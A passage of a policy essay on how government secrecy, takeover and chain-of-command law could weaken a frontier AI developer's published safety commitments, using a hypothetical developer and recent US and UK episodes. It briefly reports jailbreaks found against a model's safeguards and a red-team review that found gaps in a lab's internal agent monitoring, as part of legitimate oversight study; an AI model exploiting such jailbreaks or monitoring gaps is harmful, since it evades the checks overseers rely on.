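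An agency could have Calder's documents classified without an official reading all of them, by writing a classification guide that lists which elements of a subject are secret and for how long. Calder's staff would mark their documents by following the guide, and would not need authority to classify information themselves. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, agencies reported 58,501 original classification decisions in 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, and 49 million further decisions that applied them. That is more than 800 for every original decision. If a guide listed "results of dangerous-capability tests", Calder's engineers would routinely mark every such result as secret.

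Officials can even classify a collection of individually harmless facts if together they reveal something that meets the order's standards. For example, a table of ten scores on ordinary biology tests might show how close a secret model is to a dangerous capability, even if no single score is sensitive.

When officials can't name an earlier date or event for releasing a document, the order normally requires them to mark it for release after ten years, or up to 25 if it is more sensitive. That delay may be tolerable for a diplomatic cable, but if the public learned in 2036 that a model had crossed its threshold in 2026, it could do nothing useful about the model.

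A government that took over Calder couldn't easily retract what the developer had already published. Copies of the framework would be in archives and on other people's computers, and officials would struggle to show that releasing it again would do any damage. Developers that publish detailed thresholds while still under private control therefore give outsiders something to compare with whatever comes later.

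### Secrecy laws that already apply to private companies

Two older laws apply even to information that the government has never owned. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, all data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is secret unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers sometimes call such information "born secret", because it is secret no matter who thought of it, even if no official has marked it. The 2009 order leaves these rules in place.

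Suppose Calder tested whether its model could help design a nuclear weapon. A correct and detailed answer could count as secret data from the moment the model produced it, even if Calder were privately owned. It is uncertain how far the government can enforce this against private citizens. In 1979 it persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on whether the ban was constitutional.

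The Act would not affect Calder's pandemic threshold, because Congress has never made biological information automatically secret. The Act also does not cover most of the severe risks in safety frameworks, including cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a defence agency can tell the patent office that publishing an invention in a patent application would harm national security. The office then withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it repeatedly. Disclosing the invention anyway is a crime. The inventor can claim compensation for losses the order causes.

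If Calder applied to patent a new safeguard, such as an unusually good filter for dangerous answers, a secrecy order could stop it from explaining how the safeguard works. Developers can avoid this risk by not applying. They rarely patent test results or risk estimates anyway, so the law is unlikely to keep much of a safety framework secret.

### The unpublished rules for testing models

The US government has put much information about frontier models out of public view without taking over a developer. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order on AI security that told agencies to create a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyberattacks and cyber defence (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

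The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under this framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The order says it does not authorise requiring developers to get a licence before releasing a model.

That month, officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, to pause its public reports on models while the order took effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited by Gizmodo. Until then, the unit had been one of the few sources of published test results other than the developers.

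The administration finished the voluntary framework around the start of August but did not publish it. According to The Next Web, an official told reporters that the framework was not classified but that the benchmarks and the threshold for covered models were. The participating companies don't seem to have had much more information than the public. They commented on a draft, but after the White House presented the final version they were "essentially relying on memory", according to a September *Scoop* by Axios (2026). An August *Scoop* by Axios (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed-source models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art", one of its tests for whether a model is covered.

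Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, and sued on 1 September. It wanted to know what the framework contained, which companies were involved and what legal authority the government had for it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right also asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor.

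The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration refused to release the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in early November. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the refusal, a 30 October letter from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. The government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them in full. They include the seven-page framework, a draft executive order that discusses legal authority, and 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before its release.

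The government relied partly on a national security exemption for the framework and the 28 messages, saying that disclosure could cause "grave damage". FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1* explains that this exemption applies only to properly classified information. But in August the official had described the framework as unclassified. The official may have been mistaken, or someone may have classified it later. The 2009 order allows officials to classify a document after the public has requested it, but only one document at a time and with a senior official personally involved or directing the work.

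The government has a reasonable case for some of this secrecy. If it published its benchmarks, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and if it named its trusted partners, hackers would know whom to attack. It has much less apparent reason to hide the procedure, such as how a developer submits a model or what happens if officials object to a release. The June order already contains some of that procedure, and publishing it has done no obvious harm.

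A signatory does not break the Commitments just because a government keeps its own rules secret. Secret test results are more of a problem. Suppose the National Security Agency tests Calder's model and tells the company that the model is far better at breaking into power grids than Calder had thought. Calder should take that result into account under paragraph I, and may well raise its risk estimate. It could then publish the new estimate without the main evidence for it, or publish nothing. So a private developer that cooperates closely with its home government can become less able to explain its safety decisions to the public.

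The 28 messages suggest another disadvantage of cooperating. The government said the names of the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. A company can presumably still publish its own customer list, but once the government had used the lists in its messages, it treated the names as too dangerous to release.

### What could stay public

A state-run Calder could publish most of its framework and keep the rest in a classified annex. The 2009 order requires officials to put classified material in a separate addendum "whenever practicable" if it is only a small part of a document. The table sorts the usual contents of a framework and its accompanying reports by how American officials would probably treat them.

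| Content | Probable treatment | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of risk covered, and the general method for assessing them | Public | Many developers have already published this |
| The promise to stop above a threshold | Public | It reveals no capability |
| Steps in a test of help with biological or chemical weapons | Classified | It concerns weapons of mass destruction, and publication could increase risk |
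| Answers about nuclear weapon design | Secret automatically | The Atomic Energy Act applies |
| Detailed defences for model weights | Classified | It would show a thief where to look for weaknesses |
| Intelligence about rivals | Classified | It could expose sources and methods |
| Exact thresholds | Contestable | They show what the government will tolerate, but companies publish similar ones |
| Whether a model has crossed a threshold | Contestable | It reveals a capability, but the public needs it most |
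| Reasons for changing the framework | Contestable | They may include a secret order |

Even without secrecy rules, a careful private developer would withhold most of the items that officials would probably classify. Anthropic, for instance, already redacts details of its training methods and of the organisations it works with from its risk reports. Paragraph VII would also allow most of these omissions, so secrecy rules and the Commitments conflict mainly over the contestable items.

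Thresholds should be the easiest of these to keep public. Anthropic publishes a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Competitors and foreign governments have been able to read such thresholds for years, so an official who wanted to classify one would have to describe some damage from disclosure that has not already happened. An official could do this more plausibly for a threshold about a secret military use, such as how often a model may misidentify a target.

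Officials have a better argument for hiding that a model has crossed a threshold. A rival that learns an American model can design a new pathogen also learns that such a model is possible, and may put more money into building one. But a threshold does almost nothing to reassure the public if the developer may cross it in secret. Anthropic's announcement about its automated-research threshold came in a filing for investors, which an agency would not make.

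As a compromise, Calder could publish a single sentence on whether any model in training is above a threshold, without naming the risk or the model. A rival would learn fairly little from it, and Congress and the public would know when to start asking questions.

Calder is most likely to end up in open breach over its commitment to explain changes, since a secret order could stop it from giving its reasons. If officials allowed it, Calder might say only that it had raised a threshold "for reasons of national security". That would be honest and better than silence, but no one could judge whether the reason was good.

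Anthropic's policy addresses part of this problem. Its clause on publishing risk reports allows redactions on the basis of national security restrictions, and the company promises to disclose that a redaction exists. Readers then know that something is missing, and someone with a clearance might find out what. The clause is therefore more useful than paragraph VII, which doesn't require a signatory to say that it is withholding anything.

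The clause is weak because a government can also classify the existence of a secret. If officials ordered Anthropic to conceal a whole programme, a note announcing a redaction would reveal it. Anthropic would then have to disobey the order or break its own policy. A new board could also delete the clause, as it could any other part of the policy.

California's SB 53 contains a similar rule, which a board can't delete. It lets a developer redact its published documents to protect national security or comply with federal law. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as secrecy allows, and must keep the full text for five years. If the government owned Calder's shares, Calder would probably still have to comply. If Calder became part of a federal agency, it probably would not, because states generally can't regulate the federal government. The duty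 in the EU's AI Act would not replace California's, because the Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Federal rules alone would then determine what an absorbed Calder published. The public could still request its unclassified documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Pentagon wants to limit that access too. In June it proposed a law that would let the defence secretary withhold "controlled unclassified information", according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*. If Congress passed the law and the Pentagon had absorbed Calder, officials might be able to withhold Calder's safety framework without classifying any of it.

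## Outside evaluators when access needs government permission

A developer that can't publish its test results could still let outsiders check them. If people outside Calder's control had examined its models and were free to share their conclusions, the public wouldn't have to rely only on the word of Calder and its superiors. The Commitments call for very little outside evaluation of this kind, and a government can take away much of what developers have offered voluntarily.

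### What the Commitments say about outsiders

Under Paragraph I, signatories should consider outside test results "as appropriate". In AGORA's copy of the text, these include results from other bodies that the signatories' home governments "deem appropriate". But the paragraph doesn't require signatories to commission outside tests, so they may have no such results to consider.

Paragraph VIII includes the words "if at all", so Calder could comply with it by admitting no outsiders and publishing one sentence: "No external actor takes part in assessing our models or our framework." It could publish the same sentence after a takeover without revealing any secrets.

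The opening passage would be harder for Calder to satisfy. It commits signatories to current best practices, including "internal and external red-teaming" for severe and novel threats, without the qualifier "as appropriate". If Calder shut out all outside evaluators, it would therefore comply with paragraph VIII but break this less prominent promise. It could fix the breach by hiring just one contractor. Calder could also bring in testers from another department if a government agency had absorbed it, because the text does not define how separate from the developer an external tester must be.

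### What makes outside review useful

Outside reviewers need to be independent, meaning that the people under review can't punish them for an unwelcome finding. They also need enough access to discover problems, because an evaluator who can use only the public version of a model will miss a good deal. Finally, they need the freedom to publish what they find without the developer's consent. Otherwise, even a review with full access is mainly useful to the developer.

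*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that developers and evaluators use the same terms for levels of access. As the terms are usually used, a black-box tester can only send a model prompts and read its answers, a white-box tester can also inspect the weights, and a grey-box tester has access somewhere in between. The paper also recommends that security concerns not prevent safety-critical evaluation, but secrecy rules make that hard.

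If an agency absorbed Calder and classified most of its research, evaluators would need clearances. The government decides who gets a clearance and can revoke it, which threatens an evaluator's independence. In 1949, Oppenheimer chaired a committee that advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. In 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission revoked his clearance after a hearing on allegations that included his opposition to the bomb. The allegations also covered his associations with Communists, but other advisers had good reason to be more careful afterwards. An evaluator who lost a clearance today would struggle to get it back in court. The Supreme Court said in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance, and it left such decisions largely to the executive.

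Even someone with a security clearance may see only the secrets that officials think their job requires, a condition known as "need to know". Officials could let an evaluator see Calder's pathogen tests but not its records of attempted break-ins, on the grounds that the evaluator's job was to study pathogens. If most of the risk came from theft of the weights, the evaluator would miss it.

US agencies normally give security clearances only to American citizens, which excludes foreign safety institutes and some staff at American non-profits. Export controls can exclude foreigners even from unclassified work. Under the Commerce Department's "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, although permanent US residents are exempt.

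Secrecy agreements limit what evaluators can publish, sometimes even when the material contains no secrets. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had agreed to submit his writing to the agency for review, but he published a book about the fall of Saigon without doing so. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his earnings from the book, although it had not argued that the book contained classified information. An evaluator who signed a similar agreement would need official permission to publish anything about Calder, including a favourable report.

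### The order to cut off foreigners

In June 2026, the US government cut off foreigners' access to two AI models without classifying either. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export control directive about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, and that officials were worried about Fable 5's safeguards. In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a member of the House of Lords is quoted describing Fable as Mythos with guardrails.

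The directive required Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, "including foreign national Anthropic employees", according to the technology news site The Stack. Another member of the Lords said the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying.

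Officials cited national security. Anthropic later said the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic called the directive a "misunderstanding" and said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a potential narrow jailbreak, which works on only some forbidden requests, whereas a universal jailbreak works on almost any.

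In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), the company said officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. A ninety-minute deadline and spoken evidence do not seem to meet that standard.

Still, officials had some reason to worry about Fable 5. Four days before the shutdown, the head of red-teaming at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, said its cyber team had made "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak" of the model. But a ban on foreigners is an odd remedy for a jailbreak, because an American can use one just as well. The ban also covered the British testers looking for such flaws and any foreign employees at Anthropic working to fix them.

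Lutnick lifted the restrictions in another letter on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic brought Fable 5 back gradually and said it had clearance to release Mythos 5 to American organisations, so the end of the directive did not immediately give foreigners full access to both models.

The UK institute very probably lost access while the directive was in force. A minister told the Lords on 16 June that the institute had tested both models before their release and that the models were now unavailable worldwide, including in the United States. The minister did not say whether the institute had kept any special access. Chatham House describes the ban as covering cyber defenders from partner countries. The Next Web reported that a source close to President Trump had told the Telegraph there was "zero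 chance" of an exemption for Britain, although London denied having asked for one. The loss did limited damage to the institute's safety work because its pre-release tests were already done.

Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the administration's directive made Anthropic cut off allied governments from an important model, while the administration insisted that no AI vendor should be able to do that to the United States.

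The legal basis for restricting foreigners inside the country was also unclear. In August, a US Senate (2026) letter asked the administration which legal authorities it would use for such restrictions in future, and whether these would include export controls. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for companies, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, suggests that developers consider whether they need controls to check their users' nationality. An American evaluator with foreign staff might have to check its staff's nationality too, and then leave some of its best testers off a project.

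### British tests and American permission

By September, the administration was getting a similar result by asking. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a restricted group of partners on 1 September without first giving it to the UK institute. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations did get the model. At first this could have been one company's decision, since the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release at about the same time.

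On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. The White House wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle (*White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). A senior official gave a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The two companies had launched three more models two days before Politico's report (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

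The administration then changed its mind and let developers give the institute early access again, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) say in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the interruption lasted 17 days. They add that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, so it depends on the goodwill of companies that may be following Washington's wishes.

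There is a reasonable case for letting American agencies test first. If a new model can find unknown flaws in government networks, officials will want to repair those flaws before more people have the model, and that may justify a delay of two or three weeks. The case is weaker when the developer releases the model before the British testers can test it, because their warnings would come too late. The institute may also find dangers that American agencies miss. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said it had more overall capacity than its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

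OpenAI and Anthropic would not have broken the Commitments by agreeing to the request. The British government is not the home government of any signatory, so under paragraph I its institute is either an independent evaluator or one of the "other bodies" that a signatory's own government may deem appropriate. In September, the US government in effect said that British testing was not yet appropriate, as the text allows it to do.

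American officials also help to choose a model's other early users, as the June executive order envisaged. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that they asked OpenAI that month to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a CNBC report that, by August, Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the partners in their early-access programmes. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. An evaluator that gets a model through such a programme would need approval from officials whose own test results its findings might contradict.

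*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the country's AI safety rules. The committee also notes that most of the leading models come from companies in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model in the country. But if the US government ordered the developer not to share the model, the developer would probably obey and give up its British sales, and the institute would still not have access.

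### What outsiders can see in late 2026

Some private evaluators gained much more access while the institute's was becoming less certain. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff the kind of access its own employees have. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with four organisations that test or study AI models.

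| Evaluator | Access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access similar to an employee's | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Each works within an agreed scope | They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| UK AI Security Institute | Early access to many leading models, when companies agree to it | It publishes findings, but the government does not routinely say which models it is testing |

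The last entry reflects a parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which Narayan, a junior technology minister, said the government gave no "running commentary" on testing. So a government evaluator can be secretive even when testing another country's models.

Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. They have a similar view from the inside, but bank examiners are there by law and the bank can't ask them to leave, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

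These arrangements have already produced unwelcome findings, which is good evidence that the scrutiny is real. Two researchers, from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent three weeks examining OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported several gaps, including training runs that nobody was monitoring when the work began. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run for its most capable models. On 1 December, the UK institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network without help. The institute tested them with their safeguards off, which an ordinary customer could not do.

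Redactions are the main weakness. After METR published its redacted October assessment of Anthropic, the chair of the British committee, Liam Byrne, asked the company for the full text. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused because the missing material could help other developers move faster, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Parliament could keep that copy secret, so the fear of helping competitors is a much weaker reason for refusing this second request.

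Resident evaluators could be especially valuable if an official secretly ordered a private Calder to keep training. Calder couldn't tell them about the order, but they could see that the training run had restarted and that the risk was above the threshold. If their contract allowed it, they could publish both facts, which officials couldn't easily classify while Calder was private. This would give officials a strong reason to make Calder send the evaluators away first, and their sudden departure might be the only warning the public got.

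After a takeover, Calder's new board could end the evaluators' contracts or let them lapse. If an agency absorbed Calder, any evaluators who stayed would need clearances, and officials would decide what to redact. An agreement that allows only narrow redactions offers little protection once the law makes most of the material secret.

### A safety board in the nuclear weapons programme

Outside review can continue after a programme becomes secret. The US Department of Energy runs the plants that make and maintain nuclear warheads, and also regulates safety at those plants. In 1988, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to examine how well the department was regulating safety.

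The law gives the Board considerable independence. The president appoints up to five members, whom the Senate must confirm, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Members must be US citizens and respected experts in nuclear safety, and they may not have significant financial ties to the department or its contractors. The Board has its own technical staff with security clearances, including inspectors who work permanently at several weapons sites, and it publishes the inspectors' reports.

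Under 42 U.S.C. 2286c, the Energy Secretary must give the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board access to the plants, people and information the Board considers necessary. The Secretary may refuse information to anyone who lacks a clearance or does not need the information for their job. The Board can also hold hearings and summon witnesses. An embedded evaluator at an AI company has no comparable powers if the company stops cooperating.

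The Board can't shut down a plant or fine anyone. Its main tool is a formal recommendation, which goes through several steps under 42 U.S.C. 2286d:

1. The Board sends a draft to the Energy Secretary, who has 30 days to comment.
2. The Board sends the final version and publishes it, leaving out anything classified.
3. The secretary normally has 45 days to accept or reject it, in whole or in part, and must publish the reasons for any rejection.
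4. If the secretary rejects it, the Board can reaffirm or revise it. The secretary then makes the final decision and must explain it to Congress.

If the Board finds an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety, it also sends the recommendation to the president, who makes the decision.

The department can therefore refuse, but it has to do so in public. In 2019 it rejected the Board's recommendation about plants at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina that handle tritium, a radioactive gas used in warheads. The Board feared that a serious accident could expose workers to very high doses. The department replied that it was already making improvements, and the Board reaffirmed its recommendation. At other times, the Board's criticism has added to pressure for a halt. In 2013, after the Board's staff had found problems at the Los Alamos plutonium facility, the laboratory's director,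 rather than the Board, paused most work there because of weaknesses in its precautions against accidental nuclear chain reactions.

The Board's access has also proved less secure than the statute suggested. In May 2018, the department issued Order 140.1, which set new rules for dealing with the Board. It defined the public as people outside a site's boundary, which cast doubt on the Board's role in protecting workers. It also excluded plants that the department judged unable to endanger people outside the site, let officials withhold documents about decisions they had not yet made, and restricted direct contact between contractors' staff and the Board.

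The department said it was updating rules from 2001 and clarifying responsibilities, and that it did not intend to obstruct oversight. The Board held public hearings and told the Energy Secretary that the order was inconsistent with the law. The Board's staff also had trouble getting into some safety discussions at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and take apart warheads.

Congress mostly took the Board's side. In December 2019 it changed "ready access" in the statute to "prompt and unfettered access" and made clear that the Board's work included worker safety. The department issued a revised order in June 2020 and signed an agreement with the Board in 2022 on how they would work together.

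So independent review can continue inside a secret programme, and a review body backed by statute can win a dispute with the department it reviews. But Congress took nineteen months to correct the order, and a developer like Calder could finish a training run and start using the model in much less time.

A president can also weaken the Board without changing the law. The Board needs three members for a quorum, so leaving seats empty can stop much of its formal work. A president may appoint members who dislike the Board's role. In 2017 its chairman, Sean Sullivan, privately proposed that the White House abolish the Board.

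A similar board for a state-run Calder would be much better than a one-sentence statement that no outsiders take part. It could announce that it had recommended a halt, while keeping the test results secret, and require a cabinet secretary to explain publicly the reasons for continuing. British testers couldn't sit on the board if Congress kept the citizenship rule, but the board could ask for their advice on anything officials allowed it to share.

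Congress would also have to give an AI board a broader remit than the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has. That board may see information about nuclear weapons when it needs to, but the law excludes the safety of the weapons themselves from its functions. If Congress copied that exclusion, the new board could inspect Calder's data centre and its defences against theft, but it could not review the safety of the model.

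## Who inside government could refuse, and how a pledge could bind

A safety board like the one for nuclear weapons plants can recommend a halt, but only someone with authority over Calder's training run can order one. After a takeover, that would be Calder's own staff or the officials above them. Paragraph VI of the Commitments deals with such people.

Paragraph VI of the Seoul commitments asks signatories to carry out paragraphs I to V by "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources", and to keep reviewing how they hold themselves to account. A government department could do most of this immediately because it already has assigned roles, but the paragraph doesn't require that anyone in those roles be able to refuse.

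### What happens to an approval power

Suppose Calder had gone further than paragraph VI and adopted a framework under which training above a threshold cannot resume without a safety officer's signature. Only the board can overrule the officer, and a trust with no financial interest in Calder appoints most of the board, much like the trust at Anthropic.

If Calder is a private company under a compulsory order, the officer can still refuse to sign, the board can still back the refusal, and the trust can still replace directors who give in. But the order binds the company, so Calder would break the law if it didn't comply.

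If the government buys control of the developer, its directors can overrule the safety officer, and the trust matters only if the government lets it keep the right to appoint directors. If the developer becomes part of an agency, it no longer has a board or a trust, and the officer reports to a superior. Congress usually gives legal powers to the head of a department, who can delegate them to subordinates and take them back. Unless a statute or regulation reserves the decision for the safety officer, a superior can sign if the officer refuses.

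Something similar happened the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching because the cold could stiffen the rubber seals. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's executives reversed the advice. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the new recommendation, so his superior in Utah signed it. The shuttle broke apart the next day, killing all seven people aboard.

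After losing a second shuttle in 2003, NASA gave its engineering and safety staff their own line of authority and funding separate from the programmes they checked. Disagreements between the staff and a programme now go up both lines until someone with authority over both can settle them, which may be the head of NASA. This stops a programme manager from overruling the staff, but it doesn't stop the head of the agency from doing so.

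A superior can also weaken a safety office by cutting its staff, even if its powers stay the same. The Pentagon's operational testing office is established by statute, and its director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff by about half, saying he was removing redundant work. Paragraph VI calls for "sufficient" resources, but the government would decide what was sufficient after a takeover.

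### The duty to obey

An officer who can no longer block a training run might still refuse to take part in it, and so might the engineers who would have to restart it. Their legal position depends on whether they are soldiers or civilians.

An AI developer's staff can include military officers. In June 2025, the US Army made four technology executives, including one from OpenAI and one from Meta, part-time lieutenant colonels in its reserve. If a colonel ordered an army captain at Calder to restart the run, the captain would have very little room to object.

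Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, the president's rules for military trials, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a subordinate disobeys it at their own risk. The inference does not apply to a "patently illegal" order, such as an order to commit a crime. Lieutenant William Calley said he had been following orders when he killed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, but the military courts upheld his murder conviction. Under the manual, however, conscience or personal philosophy can't excuse disobeying an otherwise lawful order.

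An order to make a biological weapon with Calder's model would be patently illegal, because that is a federal crime, but an order to keep training the model would not be, even if the captain believed the test results and thought the decision appalling.

A soldier who refuses an order in the mistaken belief that it is illegal can be punished. In 1995, Michael New, an army medic, refused to wear United Nations insignia for a deployment to Macedonia because he believed the order was illegal. A court-martial convicted him and sentenced him to a bad-conduct discharge. In 2001, the highest military appeals court upheld the conviction and held that the judge decides whether an order was lawful, which means a soldier gets that ruling only after refusing.

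An order is also unlawful if it conflicts with a lawful order from higher up, which could help the captain. If the defence secretary has forbidden training above a threshold, the colonel has no authority to order it. But the secretary could lift the ban and give the same order, so a rule made inside a chain of command protects people only from superiors who rank below the person who made it.

Most of Calder's engineers would be civilians, who normally risk dismissal, but not prison, if they disobey. They can also resign, which a soldier usually can't do at will. 5 U.S.C. 2302 bars most federal agencies from punishing an employee for refusing an order that would require violating "a law, rule, or regulation".

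Timothy Rainey, a State Department official, refused an order to make a contractor rehire a subcontractor because he thought it would break federal procurement regulations. In 2016, a federal appeals court held that the law protected only people who refused to violate a statute. The following year, Congress extended the protection to people who refuse to violate a rule or regulation.

The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases, has sometimes treated an agency's internal policies as "rules" when employees reported violations of them. An engineer could argue that a safety framework the agency adopted is also a rule. Refusing an order on that basis would be risky, because the Board normally expects employees to obey first and complain later, and a superior with the authority to change the framework could say that the order had changed it.

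The protection does not cover the FBI, the CIA or the National Security Agency, whose staff have separate laws that mainly protect reporting. It also excludes jobs that the government has exempted from normal hiring rules because they involve making policy, and the president can exclude others. If the National Security Agency absorbed Calder, Calder's engineers could not rely on this law.

Other home governments set different limits on refusal. A French civil servant may disobey an order only if it is manifestly illegal and would seriously harm a public interest, so an engineer at a nationalised Mistral would have to show both. Under China's Civil Servant Law, an official who thinks an order is wrong may say so, but must carry it out if the superior insists. The superior then takes responsibility, unless the order was clearly illegal.

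Calder's promise in Seoul to stop would not be enough to justify an engineer's refusal in any of these countries, because the promise is not a law, a rule or an order from a superior.

### Reporting the danger instead

An engineer who has to obey an order can still report it. The same American statute protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of a law, rule or regulation, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The second ground is more useful at Calder because it doesn't require anyone to have broken a rule.

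Calder's model might not qualify. A federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be in the case of Teresa Chambers, whom the government had fired as head of the US Park Police after she spoke to a newspaper about staff shortages. A pandemic is about as bad as a danger can be, but a 3 in 1,000 chance is low, and nobody could say when it might happen. Hastings-Woodhouse expects this kind of uncertainty to cause trouble for whistleblowers in a state AI project, and discusses a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

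An employee with classified test results loses the statute's protection by giving them to a newspaper, but keeps it by taking them to an inspector general, who investigates misconduct inside an agency, or to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblower cases. The statute also protects some classified disclosures to Congress, but not if the information came from an intelligence agency or reveals intelligence sources.

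These officials can investigate and report, but they can't order Calder to stop training, and the president can try to remove them. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general in one night without giving Congress the thirty days' notice the law requires. A federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

As long as Calder is private, California's SB 53 protects employees who assess the company's most serious risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities. A federal takeover could end both that protection and the state's power over Calder's publications.

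### Turning the promise into a rule

The engineers would have a much better case for refusing an order to continue if it broke an actual rule. Congress or an agency could write Calder's promise to stop into several kinds of document, and the choice of document would determine who could set the promise aside.

| Form of the promise | Who could waive or withdraw it | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
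| Statute | Congress, or officials to whom the statute gives a waiver | Courts, Congress through its control of money, staff who refuse to break it |
| Formal regulation | The agency that issued it, by repealing it | Courts, if somebody affected can sue; staff who refuse to break it |
| Presidential directive | The president, or officials the directive names | The president and senior officials |
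| Internal policy | Whoever issued it, and their superiors | Superiors, and perhaps staff who refuse to break it |
| Contract | The parties to it | The other party, usually for money |

**A statute** is the strongest of these. Congress could forbid any agency from spending money on training a model whose residual risk is above a set threshold. If the ban were in a funding law, an official who knowingly paid for the training could be committing a crime. The captain and the civilian engineer could then both lawfully refuse.

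A president might reply that the ban interferes with the role of commander in chief. That argument would be stronger against a law about how to fight a battle. The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise and fund armies, and deciding which weapons to develop is closely related to that power.

The wording would also have to be precise, because agencies can get around a statute too. By law, the Pentagon may not move a major weapon beyond low-rate production until it has completed operational tests. It approved full-rate production of the F-35 fighter only in March 2024, after Lockheed Martin had delivered more than 900 of the jets from low-rate production. An AI agency could similarly avoid a statute's requirements by calling a huge training run a pilot.

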